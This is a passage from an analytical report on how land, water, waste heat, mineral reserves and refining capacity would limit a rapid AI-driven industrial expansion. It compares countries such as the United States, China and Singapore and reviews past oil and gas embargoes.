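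Other estimates are higher. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, found 59 watts of panel capacity per square metre at farms whose panels turn to follow the sun and 87 watts at farms with fixed panels, which can stand closer together. SEIA, the American solar industry's trade association, cites a national laboratory's estimate that solar farms on 0.6 per cent of the country's land could supply all its electricity, or about 9 watts of electricity per square metre. At that density, five doublings would take 19 per cent of the land instead of 9 per cent. At 6 watts, they would take more than a quarter, and solar farms would cover the whole country after about seven doublings.

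The 40 watts per square metre comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, where the panels in Binder's minimal solar system lie flat on the ground with no gaps between them. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panels convert a quarter of that to electricity, and dust, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth, to 40 watts. Batteries for the night waste some of the power, so the system needs about 35 per cent more panels for each watt delivered, which lowers the output to about 30 watts per square metre.

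All these calculations count doublings of electricity, not output. Better efficiency would allow more doublings of output, while replacing fuels with electricity would use up some of the growth in electricity. Dwarkesh Patel said in his interview with Handmer that electricity supplies about a third of the energy used in a modern economy. If one unit of electricity can replace three of fuel, as Binder assumes, electrifying everything would take about three-quarters of a doubling.

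Land limits would also change how countries rank in electricity supply. China now uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but the two have almost the same area, so they would be about equal if both were covered with solar panels. Australia now generates only a sixteenth as much as the United States but could generate more than four-fifths as much if both were covered. A large economy on a small territory would lose its advantage unless it could use land elsewhere, as Singapore would have to do almost immediately.

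### How many years the land would last

The number of years until the land is full depends on how quickly electricity doubles and whether that pace changes. The last column below is for the United States at 20 watts per square metre.

| Pace of growth | Years for 5 doublings | Years for 8.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 2 years | 10 | 17 |
| Every doubling takes 20 months | 8.3 | 14 |
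| Every doubling takes 1.2 years | 6 | 10 |
| The first takes 4 years, the second 2, and the rest 1.2 each | 9.6 | 14 |
| The first takes 4 years, and each later one is a fifth shorter | 13 | 17 |
| The first takes 4 years, and each later one is half as long | 7.8 | 8.0 |

Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months. The fourth row combines Binder's forecast for the first two doublings of electricity with the maximum growth rate calculated from American production methods. In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Davidson's two-country equation.

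When doublings shorten that sharply, raising the ceiling has almost no effect on when the country reaches it. Increasing the yield from 10 to 40 watts would delay that date by about 12 days, although the country would end up with four times as much electricity. If every doubling took 1.2 years, the same increase would delay the date by 2.4 years.

Forethought suggests that engineers might shorten doubling times by designing smaller and smaller machines. Small objects have more surface for their mass, so they can absorb materials faster, and bacteria multiply faster than large organisms. Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours interview, objected that an industrial economy is more like a large, complicated organism, which would multiply slowly. Shulman replied that large animals grow slowly partly because food is hard to find, and that farmers who give chickens unlimited food can raise them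 to an enormous size in six weeks. He expects solar technology eventually to allow energy supply to double in about a month. At that rate, solar installations would fill the United States in less than nine months.

If a follower had as much land as the leader and grew at the same pace two years behind, it would fill its land two years later. If electricity doubled every 1.2 years, the leader would have about three times as much as the follower until the leader reached the ceiling. The gap would close over the next two years if the follower was still free to build.

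### Farms, reserves and landowners

No government would cover a whole country with solar panels, but each halving of the land available for them removes only one doubling. If farms, forests, towns and nature reserves kept three-quarters of American land, the country would lose two doublings and still have 6.5, enough for a 90-fold increase. If they kept 95 per cent, it would have just over four.

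Farmland would be the first land to face competition from solar power. About 83 per cent of American utility-scale solar development has been on agricultural land, according to the Kleinman Center's *The Use and Potential of Agrivoltaics in the United States*. Developers like farmland because it is often flat, sunny, clear of trees and available in large parcels. Of the 719 western solar farms, 38 per cent are on former cropland, according to Energy Central's *US study maps utility-scale solar land use with new AI framework*.

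The US Department of Energy has projected that solar power could need up to 10 million acres by 2050. Five doublings at 20 watts per square metre would take about 20 times as much land, roughly half the area of American cropland. Developers could put many of the panels in deserts, and some farmers could graze sheep or grow crops among them. But farmers could not outbid solar developers for good land, because at that power density and 3 cents per kWh, a hectare would earn about $50,000 a year from electricity, compared with roughly $2,000 from maize. A country that wanted to keep its farms would have to protect them by law or rely on imported food.

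Landowners could also delay construction. The US federal government owns more than a quarter of the country's land, enough for five doublings without taking any private property. However, much of that land is in Alaska, where there is little winter sun. Disputes over land for power lines are one reason Handmer expects very large users, such as data centres and aluminium plants, to build their own power stations.

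Shulman accepts that rich countries often block valuable construction. In New York and San Francisco, building restrictions have pushed house prices to several times construction costs. Shulman expects competition between countries to weaken such restrictions, much as Binder expects competition between American states to do. The United Arab Emirates, for example, might increase its income a hundredfold by hosting factories that the United States refused to permit.

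A small country could start an expansion this way but could not take it far on its own territory. Solar farms covering all of the United Arab Emirates, roughly 84,000 square kilometres, would supply about 1.7 TW at 20 watts per square metre. That is more than three times current American electricity generation, but less than 1 per cent of what the United States could produce on its own land. The Emirates could therefore lead for a few years before needing territory elsewhere, and a large country that changed its mind soon enough could overtake them.

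Nuclear power needs much less land. A typical American plant produces about 300 watts per square metre of its site, so 16 TW would take up about 0.6 per cent of the country, not counting uranium mines. Binder still thinks nuclear power is a poor basis for very fast growth, because each reactor is a large project and takes a long time to build.

Nuclear power has also met more political resistance than solar farms mostly have. Shulman says safety rules made it uncompetitive in most countries, and points out that Germany and Japan turned against it even though coal smoke kills far more people. He thinks governments could turn against nuclear power without falling far behind because cheap nuclear electricity gave a country like France only a modest advantage, and France could not supply the rest of the world. A country that refused to let its economy double every year would fall behind much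 faster.

Even reactors would not give Singapore much room. After five doublings, they would occupy nearly the whole country.

### Water

A growing economy could also run short of fresh water. The United States withdrew about 445 cubic kilometres of water in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. Power plants took 41 per cent, mainly for cooling, and irrigation took 37 per cent. Factories with their own supply took 5 per cent, or about 20 cubic kilometres. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres evaporated about 0.07 cubic kilometres on site in 2023, less than 0.02 per cent of the 2015 national withdrawals.

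Water withdrawals overstate the problem, because power plants return about 97 per cent of the water to rivers, lakes or the sea. Solar panels need hardly any water, so an economy that switched from coal and gas to solar power could greatly reduce its largest use of water while producing more electricity.

Factories are the most likely source of growing demand for water. If they kept using as much water per unit of output, they would need about 650 cubic kilometres a year after five doublings, 50% more than the whole country withdraws now. Rivers and aquifers in many places could not supply that much. Recycling water inside factories and desalinating seawater would help.

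Modern desalination plants use about 3.5 kWh for each cubic metre of fresh water. Desalinating all the water the United States withdraws would take about 1,560 billion kWh a year, or 35 per cent of current electricity generation. After five doublings of electricity supply, desalinating the same amount of water would take 1.1 per cent of generation.

That comparison is too favourable if water use grows along with the economy. Desalinating the water for factories, the users most likely to grow, would take about 1.6 per cent of today's electricity, and that share would stay the same if their water use and the electricity supply grew at the same rate. A coastal country can therefore replace scarce fresh water with desalinated seawater by using a little more electricity. Israel and several Gulf states already get most of their drinking water from the sea.

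Desalinated water also has to be pumped to inland areas. Lifting a cubic metre by 1,000 metres takes about 3.4 kWh with good pumps, nearly as much as removing the salt. Denver is about 1,600 metres above sea level, so desalinating water and lifting it there would take at least 9 kWh per cubic metre, plus the energy to push it through more than 1,000 kilometres of pipe. A rich economy could afford this, but it would have to build the pipes across other people's land. It would usually be easier to put factories that use a lot of water on the coast and leave the solar farms inland.

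Landlocked countries such as Mongolia and Ethiopia do not have that choice. They would have to bring seawater through a neighbour, which could cut off the supply. Desalination would therefore make them dependent on other countries, as importing fuel does.

### The waste-heat limit

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and has to get warmer to radiate more. The waste-heat limit is the level of energy use at which this warming becomes noticeable.

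The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, so 500 TW of added heat comes to about 1 watt per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 watts per square metre and would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. At the same ratio, 500 TW would eventually add about 0.75°C.

Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* starts from world energy use of 20 TW and assumes it grows tenfold each century. Energy use would then reach 500 TW in about 140 years. If it doubled every 1.2 years, it would reach that level in less than six years.

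Some energy sources add much more heat than others. Burning coal or splitting uranium releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Sunlight arrives anyway, and Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* explains that nearly all of it eventually becomes heat, whatever captures it. Solar panels therefore add only the heat from sunlight that the ground would have reflected.

Solar panels can add a lot of heat where they cover pale desert, which reflects about 35 per cent of sunlight, compared with about 10 per cent for a panel. Where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel adds 50 watts of heat and produces at most 40 watts of electricity. The table uses the same panel for each kind of ground.

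| Source of electricity | Heat added per watt of electricity | Electricity supply that adds 500 TW of heat |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 3 W | 170 TW |
| Solar on pale desert | 1.25 W | 400 TW |
| Solar on cropland that reflects 20% | 0.5 W | 1,000 TW |
| Solar on dark ground that reflects 10% | About 0 | No heat limit |

The solar figures are slightly too high, because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway. Even so, solar farms warm the planet most in the places where they do least harm to crops and forests.

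The heat from reactors reduces nuclear power's advantage over solar. Reactors would free the United States from its land limit, but at 170 TW, after about 8.4 doublings, American reactors alone would add 500 TW of heat. Solar farms would fill the country's land after almost the same number of doublings, but would warm the planet less. In Singapore the problem would be local. After five doublings, its reactors would release more than four times as much heat as the sunlight falling on the island, and most of that heat would have to go into the sea.

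### A ceiling for the whole planet

Shulman puts the ceiling much higher. About 200,000 TW of sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere, and he suggests that people might harvest 5 or 10 per cent of it, or come close to whatever energy use the Earth can sustain. Harvesting 5 to 10 per cent would provide 10,000 to 20,000 TW, more than a million watts for every person alive. If computers and robots were as energy-efficient as living things, a million watts could run 50,000 artificial brains at 20 watts each, or 10,000 human-sized robots at 100 watts each.

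This is only nine or ten doublings above current world energy use, but it would be hard to reach. Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would supply 6,000 TW, or about 40 watts per square metre. At that rate, even 10,000 TW would require panels on about half the Earth's surface, including much of the oceans. Panels near the theoretical maximum efficiency for Binder's design could supply 10,000 TW from an area nearly as large as all the land.

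Heat also limits energy use. Nuclear plants producing 10,000 TW of electricity would add about 60 watts of heat per square metre and make the planet uninhabitable. Solar panels could avoid this only if they were mostly on dark surfaces, or if people offset the warming by reflecting more sunlight elsewhere. Shulman's range is therefore better read as an upper limit for solar power than as a safe level of energy use from any source.

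Land belongs to particular countries, but one country's waste heat warms all the others. Shulman compares this problem to climate change and suggests that governments might give each state a quota for the heat it releases. They could base the quotas on population, past economic contribution or both, and he thinks the quotas could spread wealth more evenly than land does.

The rule for sharing a global heat limit would largely decide which country led. Suppose governments agree to a total of 500 TW and count every watt of electricity as one watt of heat. If they share it by population, China receives about 84 TW and the United States about 21 TW. The United States could then double its current electricity use 5.4 times, about three fewer doublings than its land would allow. Singapore could double its use nearly six times, far more than its land could supply. If governments share the total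 by current economic output instead, the United States receives about a quarter, or 125 TW, and can double its use eight times.

A leading country would have little reason to accept a quota based on population if it already used more than its share. It could also use up the heat limit before other countries had grown enough to need it. At 1.2 years per doubling, the heat it released would rise from an eighth of the limit to the full limit in 3.6 years. Most of the rise in temperature would come later still, because the oceans warm slowly. Governments would therefore have to agree on quotas before they could feel the effect, and they took 23 years to go from the first United Nations climate convention to the Paris Agreement.

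## Whether domestic minerals run out, or only domestic refining

Governments know how much land their countries have, but they can only estimate how much metal lies beneath it. A country with plenty of ore can still depend on foreign suppliers, because companies have to crush and refine the ore before anyone can make a motor or a chip from the metal, and mines and refineries are often in different countries. Building refineries can fix a shortage of refining capacity but not a shortage of ore.

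### Reserves, ore grades and by-products

Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably at today's prices with today's methods. Resources include reserves plus known deposits that are not yet worth mining and deposits that geologists expect to find. Reserves therefore grow when prices rise, methods improve or a company pays for more drilling, although nothing has changed underground. Reserve figures also depend on the reporting standard. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's annual minerals handbook, lists 100 million tonnes of copper reserves for Australia, but only 27 million under the stricter code Australian companies use to report to investors.

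Ore grade is the percentage of metal in the rock. In 1900 miners dug copper ore with a grade of about 2 per cent, so a tonne of copper took 50 tonnes of ore. Today's grade is about 0.5 per cent, and a tonne takes 200. Each halving of the grade doubles the rock that miners have to dig and crush. Smelting costs do not change, because mills first separate out the metal-bearing grains, and the concentrate they send to the smelter is about 30 per cent copper whatever the ore's grade. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Fizaine and Court's comparison of 34 metals, which implies that halving the grade raises the energy the whole process needs by about half.

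Costs might not always rise so gradually. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals such as copper, nickel, zinc and gold occur in two different forms. In ore, they form separate mineral grains that a mill can sort out. Elsewhere their atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and a refiner would have to break down all of that rock chemically to extract them, which might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Skinner's barrier, the grade below which this jump in energy occurs, is probably about 0.1 per cent for copper. Iron, aluminium and manganese are so common that they have no such barrier. The idea remains a hypothesis because mining companies have had little reason to survey rock that is too poor to mine.

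Some metals are produced mainly as by-products of others. Most cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, and most gallium from plants that process bauxite, the ore of aluminium. A higher price does little to increase the supply of these metals, because mining companies don't double the size of a copper mine just to get more cobalt. The problem would be smaller if the whole economy grew at the same rate, since refiners could recover twice as much gallium if aluminium production doubled. Shortages occur when demand for a by-product grows faster than demand for the main metal.

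### How much harder mining would become

Binder estimates how much more capital mining would need per tonne of metal if the economy were larger and used metals in the same proportions as today.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 times the capital | 1.2 | 1.4 | None in the ground |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Electricity for smelting |
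| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Falling grades |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Little high-grade ore |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Always mixed with other rare earths |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Very few deposits |

Dysprosium helps magnets keep their strength when hot. It occurs with other rare earths in fixed proportions, so producing one tonne means mining and processing 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths. Miners would have to store or discard whatever they could not sell. Iridium is rarer still, and the world produces only seven or eight tonnes a year. One kind of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, needs about 400 kg of iridium per gigawatt, so a year's output is enough for about 19 GW.

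Cost increases of this size hardly slow growth, as the section on Binder's model explained. But the estimates stop once the economy has grown tenfold, which is only 3.3 doublings. By then miners would be digging copper ore graded at 0.15 per cent, which is too poor for today's mills to process economically and close to Skinner's barrier. Binder accepts that the extrapolation probably breaks down there.

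Binder also assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy would require mining as much again. This estimate of copper in use seems too high. The International Copper Association's *New Dynamic Model Provides Global Copper Stock-and-Flow Landscape* (2017) estimated that 441 million tonnes were in use in 2015, when miners had extracted about 600 million. The stock in use was growing by about 14 million tonnes a year. If that continued, about 580 million tonnes are in use now, and doubling the stock would take roughly a quarter less copper than Binder assumes.

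That correction does not make copper plentiful enough for five doublings. According to Flanagan, the world has 980 million tonnes of reserves, and its identified resources contain 1,500 million tonnes. Geologists expect to find another 3,500 million. If miners extracted all the identified and undiscovered copper, about 5,600 million tonnes would be in use. After five doublings, an economy 32 times as large would need 18,600 million tonnes at today's ratio of copper use to output, so it would have to cut that ratio by 70 per cent.

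Binder's minimal solar system would need much less copper than that. Supplying the United States with 16 TW, five doublings of its present electricity, would take about 14 million tonnes, less than a third of American reserves. Caesium and iodine, which the design uses in its light-absorbing crystals, would run short first. The world's known caesium reserves would run out at about 60 TW and its iodine reserves at about 70 TW, while tin reserves would last until roughly 500 TW. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and engineers could probably design cells without caesium.

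Recycling would matter too, because Binder designed the system to last only a year. Rebuilding a 16 TW system annually without recovering any caesium would exhaust world reserves in about four years.

### Copper in the United States

World totals cannot show whether one country would run short. Copper is a useful test, because an electrified economy needs a lot of it and American data are good. If a country has S tonnes in use and its miners can extract another Q tonnes, the number of times it can double its stock is:

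N = log2(1 + Q/S)

Estimates of S differ widely. USGS's *Metal Stocks in Use in the United States* estimated it at 117 million tonnes for 2002. *Analysis of the Quantity and Average Age of Copper in-Use Stock* (2017) found a peak of 69 million in 2007, and *Stocks and flows of copper in the U.S.* found that about 72 million had accumulated since 1970. The table uses 70 and 117 million. American reserves are 47 million tonnes. The resource figures come from USGS's *1998 Assessment of Undiscovered Deposits of Gold, Silver, Copper, Lead, and Zinc*, which estimated 260 million tonnes in identified deposits and 290 million in undiscovered ones.

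| Copper that miners extract | US doublings, if 70 million tonnes are in use | US doublings, if 117 million are in use | World doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves only | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Identified resources | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Identified and undiscovered resources | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

American mines have extracted roughly 35 million tonnes since 1998, which lowers the American figures in the last two rows by less than 0.2.

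American copper reserves are too small to double the country's stock of copper in use even once. But if miners could use every deposit, the United States could double its stock almost as many times as the world could. Relative to the copper already in use, American deposits are somewhat smaller than the world's, and American reserves are much smaller. Drilling, new equipment or higher prices could turn some deposits into reserves, but others will probably stay too deep or too low-grade to mine, and some that geologists expect may not exist.

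China's position looks worse. *Understanding the Spatial and Temporal Patterns of Copper In-Use Stocks in China* estimated that 48 to 60 million tonnes of copper were in use there in 2012. If China has added 8 million tonnes a year since then, it now has around 155 million in use. The 8 million is a guess based on its refineries' current output of 14 million tonnes a year. China's reserves of 41 million tonnes would allow about a third of a doubling of the stock in use.

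For the United States, the speed of mining would become a problem before the amount of ore did. Doubling the copper stock in four years, to match Binder's first doubling of electricity, would take 17 to 29 million tonnes a year. American mines produced 1 million tonnes in 2025, and all the world's mines produced 23 million. Buildings account for 42 per cent of American copper use, and an industrial expansion might not need more copper in houses. Even with buildings excluded, the doubling would require at least ten times today's American mine output.

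Recycling would not close the gap. Scrap provides about 30 per cent of the American copper supply today, but most of it comes from factory offcuts and products made years ago. In an economy that doubled every year or two, there would be few old products to recycle compared with the new ones being made. Recycling would mainly keep the country from losing metal it already had.

### Ore in one country, refineries in another

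The United States imports copper and many other minerals. USGS's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) reports that imports supplied more than half of American consumption of 54 non-fuel minerals in 2025, and all of it for 16 of them. The table gives net imports as a percentage of consumption.

| Material | Net imports | Leading sources |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 100% | Canada, Japan, China |
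| Natural graphite | 100% | China, Canada, Mozambique |
| Manganese | 100% | Gabon, South Africa, Malaysia |
| Tantalum | 100% | China, Australia, Germany |
| Cobalt | 79% | Norway, Finland, Canada |
| Tin | 77% | Peru, Bolivia, Indonesia |
| Bauxite | Over 75% | Jamaica, Turkey, Guyana |
| Rare earths | 67% | China, Malaysia, Estonia |
| Copper | 57% | Chile, Canada, Peru |
| Nickel | 41% | Canada, Norway, Australia |

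These percentages don't distinguish a lack of ore from a lack of refineries, but trade figures suggest that processing is the larger weakness. In 2025 the United States exported $5.6 billion more raw minerals than it imported, but imported $185 billion more processed metals and materials than it exported. The second figure exaggerates the shortage of critical metals because it includes many ordinary processed goods.

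History supports the same conclusion. In the mid-1990s the United States was the world's dominant lithium producer and nearly equalled China in rare earths. It now imports more than half of its lithium and two-thirds of its rare earths. The world now uses far more of both, and American production has not kept up. China's lead in permanent magnets is also fairly recent. The International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* reports that China made about half of the world's permanent magnets two decades ago and makes almost 95 per cent now.

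Both mining and refining limit the domestic copper supply. American miners export about a third of the copper they mine, as ore or concentrate, and the country has only two smelters that process ore. If the United States smelted those exports at home, it could replace about a fifth of its net imports of refined copper. It would have to mine more to replace the rest.

China has the opposite weakness. It mined 1.8 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and refined 14 million, so most of the copper it refined came from foreign ore and from scrap. It also buys more than a billion tonnes of iron ore a year, mainly from Australia and Brazil. The next table compares mining with refining, using copper figures from Flanagan, cobalt figures from Langford in the trade magazine *Skillings*, and a rare earth refining figure from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put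 critical mineral security at risk* (2026).

| Material | Largest miner | Largest refiner |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile, 23% | China, 48% |
| Cobalt | Democratic Republic of Congo, 76% | China, over 75% |
| Rare earths for magnets | China, about 60% | China, 85% |

Refining of other minerals is also concentrated. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the largest refining country's share, averaged across key energy minerals, rose from 68 per cent in 2020 to 70 per cent in 2025. Indonesia is the largest refiner of nickel, and China of most of the others.

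Suppliers would therefore have different kinds of leverage over an American leader and a Chinese one. The American leader would depend on one rival government for many refined metals, but could end that dependence by building refineries. The Chinese leader would lack ore, which it could not fix by building, but could buy copper from Chile, Congo, Peru and other countries. Cobalt ore is an exception, because Congo's share of mining is nearly as large as China's share of refining.

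Refineries also need chemicals, some of which are themselves by-products. Producers of copper, nickel, cobalt and rare earths use sulphuric acid, often made from sulphur recovered from oil and gas. The Middle East produces a quarter of the world's sulphur, according to the IEA, and half of the seaborne trade passes through the Strait of Hormuz. An economy that gave up oil and gas would lose this cheap source of sulphur, though copper smelters could make some acid from the sulphur in their ore.

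### How long new mines and refineries take

The IEA expects world demand for critical minerals almost to double by 2040 under governments' stated policies. Lithium demand would more than triple, and copper demand would rise by about 7 million tonnes a year. Even at that pace, the mines now operating or announced would fall about a quarter short of copper demand in 2035. The previous forecast put the gap at about 30 per cent, and it could narrow further as companies announce more mines. An automated economy would need far more. Doubling just the American copper stock in four years would take more than twice as much copper a year as the IEA expects the whole world to add to its annual demand by 2040.

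Production of some minerals has grown much faster than that of copper. Lithium demand grew by about 25 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, fast enough to double in three years, yet lithium's price fell by 24 per cent in 2025. Mining can therefore expand quickly when demand is strong and deposits are plentiful. But lithium started from a very small base, and production is still only 290,000 tonnes a year.

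Iron is at the other extreme. Americans had 4.1 billion tonnes of steel in use in 2002, so doubling that stock in four years would take about a billion tonnes of new steel a year. American iron mines can now produce 40 million tonnes of ore a year. The world has more than 800 billion tonnes of iron ore resources, so the difficulty would be opening mines and steelworks fast enough.

Restarting an old mine takes less time than building a new one, which Akimitsu says takes four to five years. Mountain Pass, a rare-earth mine in California, resumed work in 2017 and supplied around 15 per cent of the world's rare earths by 2020, according to Klimek and colleagues. But most of its concentrate went to China for refining, and in 2025 the mine's operator was still expanding its own processing plant.

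Rare-earth refining is difficult because the elements are so chemically similar that plants have to separate them in hundreds of steps. It also produces hazardous waste. New American projects and higher Malaysian output helped reduce China's share of refining from over 90 per cent in 2023 to 85 per cent in 2025. The IEA projects that it will fall to 70 per cent by 2035 if companies finish the planned plants on time. Outside China, planned refineries could process only about two-thirds of the rare earths that planned mines would produce by then, and planned magnet factories could use only one-third. Only a handful of companies outside China make some of the necessary equipment, often at much higher prices and with long waits.

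Money is a smaller obstacle, because the extra cost would add little to the price of the final product. Rare earths make up around 40 per cent of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1 per cent of the value of a car. Even if refining outside China doubled their price, the car would cost less than 1 per cent more. Governments have begun to pay for the plants, committing $65 billion in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023. But total investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025, partly because volatile prices made new projects risky.

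An economy that doubled every 1.2 years would double more than seven times by 2035. Refineries built at today's pace would come too late for that growth. Refining depends mostly on equipment and know-how, which an economy with abundant AI and robots should be good at producing. Its robots might build refineries much faster, but nobody has yet built one that way, so the time it would save is unknown.

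### What substitutes would cost

Aluminium is copper's main substitute. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, it conducts 61 per cent as much electricity as copper through a wire of the same thickness, but is a third as dense. An aluminium wire that carries the same current therefore has a cross-section 1.6 times as large and weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which is acceptable in most factories but awkward in a robot's arm.

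Smelting aluminium takes about 15,000 kWh a tonne. Replacing as much copper as the whole American stock would need 35 to 58 million tonnes of aluminium, and smelting it would take between 12 and 20 per cent of one year's American electricity. The country could supply that much if it spread the work over several years. Manufacturers have so far kept using copper despite its high price, so they seem to value the space it saves or find redesign expensive.

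Switching to aluminium could also replace one import with another. The United States has copper ore but buys most of its bauxite from countries such as Jamaica and Turkey. Geology would not force this dependence to continue, because aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust and is abundant in ordinary clay. Companies use bauxite because it is cheaper to process.

Battery makers are already switching away from cobalt, so the IEA has lowered its forecast of cobalt demand. Most cobalt-free batteries use iron and phosphate instead. They store less energy per kilogram, which shortens the range of a car or the working time of a robot but hardly matters for a stationary battery at a solar farm. Chinese companies make most of them, so other countries that give up cobalt still depend on Chinese factories.

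Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace. Ferrite magnets, which contain iron and no rare earths, hold about one-tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume. Some motors use no permanent magnets, but they tend to be heavier or less efficient. According to Klimek and colleagues, 95 per cent of the motors that drive electric vehicles contain rare-earth magnets. A conveyor belt can use a heavier motor with little loss, but a humanoid robot has motors in most of its joints, and extra weight in the wrist requires stronger motors in the elbow and shoulder. A country short of rare earths might therefore save them for robots and vehicles and use other motors in its factories.

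### Which shortages would last

Some metals used in AI hardware are already becoming more expensive. *AI boom turns copper, aluminum and niche metals into 'compute metals'* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in the first half of 2026 prices rose by 158 per cent for tantalum, 60 per cent for indium and more than 40 per cent for tin. Manufacturers use tantalum in small components that store charge, indium in fast optical connections and tin in solder. A Chinese industry official blamed limits on mining as well as rising demand.

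AI servers have much less effect on copper. The newspaper estimates that each high-performance training server contains 15 to 30 kg of copper, so a million servers would contain at most 30,000 tonnes, about 0.1 per cent of world mine output. The power plants and grids for those servers would need more copper than the servers themselves.

Shortages caused by too few refineries should be temporary. Shortages of dysprosium, gallium and graphite are mainly of this kind. At today's pace, the United States would probably depend on Chinese refining for at least another decade, since China would still have 70 per cent of rare-earth refining in 2035 even if every project opened on schedule. An automated economy might shorten that dependence to a few years, but it could most need to grow during those years.

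Shortages caused by geology could last longer, though some matter more than others. Most iridium and related metals come from three areas in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Factories use so little of them that a country could stockpile several years' supply, and hydrogen producers can choose electrolysers that need none. Manganese is a bigger problem for the United States because steelmakers use roughly 10 kg per tonne of steel. Doubling the 2002 steel stock would take about 40 million tonnes of manganese, twice the world's annual output. The ore is abundant worldwide and several countries supply it, but a large American expansion would need either imports throughout or a way to use much poorer domestic ore.

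Copper lies between the two groups. It should be available for the first two or three doublings if mines open quickly enough, but after that aluminium would have to replace it in most uses. Nodules of metal ore on the deep-sea floor could add about 15 per cent to the identified copper resources on land, and they hold more nickel and cobalt than all reserves on land.

Better surveys could change these conclusions. Binder's copper estimates use worldwide data on how much metal exists at each grade. The same data for American deposits would show how much of the 550 million tonnes miners could extract before grades fell below 0.2 per cent. Sampling rock with 0.05 to 0.2 per cent copper would test Skinner's barrier directly. If such rock contained many separate copper grains, the later doublings would be cheaper than Binder expects.

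The first large rare-earth plants outside China will be better evidence about refined metals than any survey. If they open on time and sell all their output without subsidies, other countries can end their dependence on Chinese refining within a few years of deciding to. If new mines are still shipping their concentrate to China in the early 2030s, a fast-growing leader should expect to need Chinese refineries for its first several doublings.

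## What happened when suppliers cut off fuels and minerals

A country's dependence on Chinese refineries or foreign oil is a political problem only if the supplier can use that dependence to win concessions. Governments have tried this many times, with mixed results.

### Oil in 1941 and 1973

The United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil before the Second World War. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and American officials then refused to release money for oil. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies joined in, and Japan lost about nine-tenths of its oil imports. It had less than two years' supply in storage, and its programme to make fuel from coal had fallen far short of its targets.

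The American government wanted Japan to withdraw from Indochina and China, but Japan's leaders refused. Their fuel stocks shrank every month, so they chose to fight while their navy could still sail. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December and seized the oilfields of the East Indies early in 1942. The embargo had lasted just over four months and had not yet done much economic damage. It failed partly because it threatened so much. Japan could save its oil supply only by giving up its central aims, and its leaders preferred to take the oil by force.

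In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States, the Netherlands and a few other countries they considered supporters of Israel. The United States then imported about a third of its oil, though much less than a third came from Arab countries. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts the world's loss at 5 million barrels a day, according to Fortune (2026). That was 8 to 9 per cent of world output at the time.

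Targeting particular countries in the 1973 Arab oil embargo achieved little, because oil companies sent them oil from elsewhere. The general cut in production hurt all importers. The price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12, so exporters earned far more from slightly less oil. US economic output fell by about 3 per cent in the recession that followed. Economists still disagree about how much of that fall was due to oil, since inflation and interest rates were already rising.

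The Arab producers demanded that Israel leave the territory it had occupied in 1967, but Israel did not withdraw. They did get statements closer to the Arab position from the European Community and Japan, which both relied heavily on Arab oil. The embargo on the United States ended after five months. Buyers spent much longer reducing their dependence. They founded the IEA in 1974 to coordinate emergency stocks, and France raised nuclear power's share of its electricity from under a tenth to about three-quarters by 1990.

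### Russian gas in 2022

Germany bought 55 per cent of its gas from Russia in 2021, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). That gas provided about 15 per cent of all the energy Germany used. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued fiercely about whether their economy could survive without Russian gas.

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast in *What if?* (2022) that ending all Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3 per cent in the short run. Others predicted economic collapse. For comparison, German GDP had fallen by 4.5 per cent in the first year of the pandemic.

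The disagreement was largely about the elasticity of substitution. Suppose gas makes up 1 per cent of an economy's costs and its supply falls by 30 per cent. The equation used earlier for an input of this size gives these losses:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0 | 30% |

People who expected collapse implicitly assumed an elasticity close to zero, as though every factory needed a fixed amount of gas for each unit it made. An elasticity of only 0.1 makes the loss small enough for a rich country to bear.

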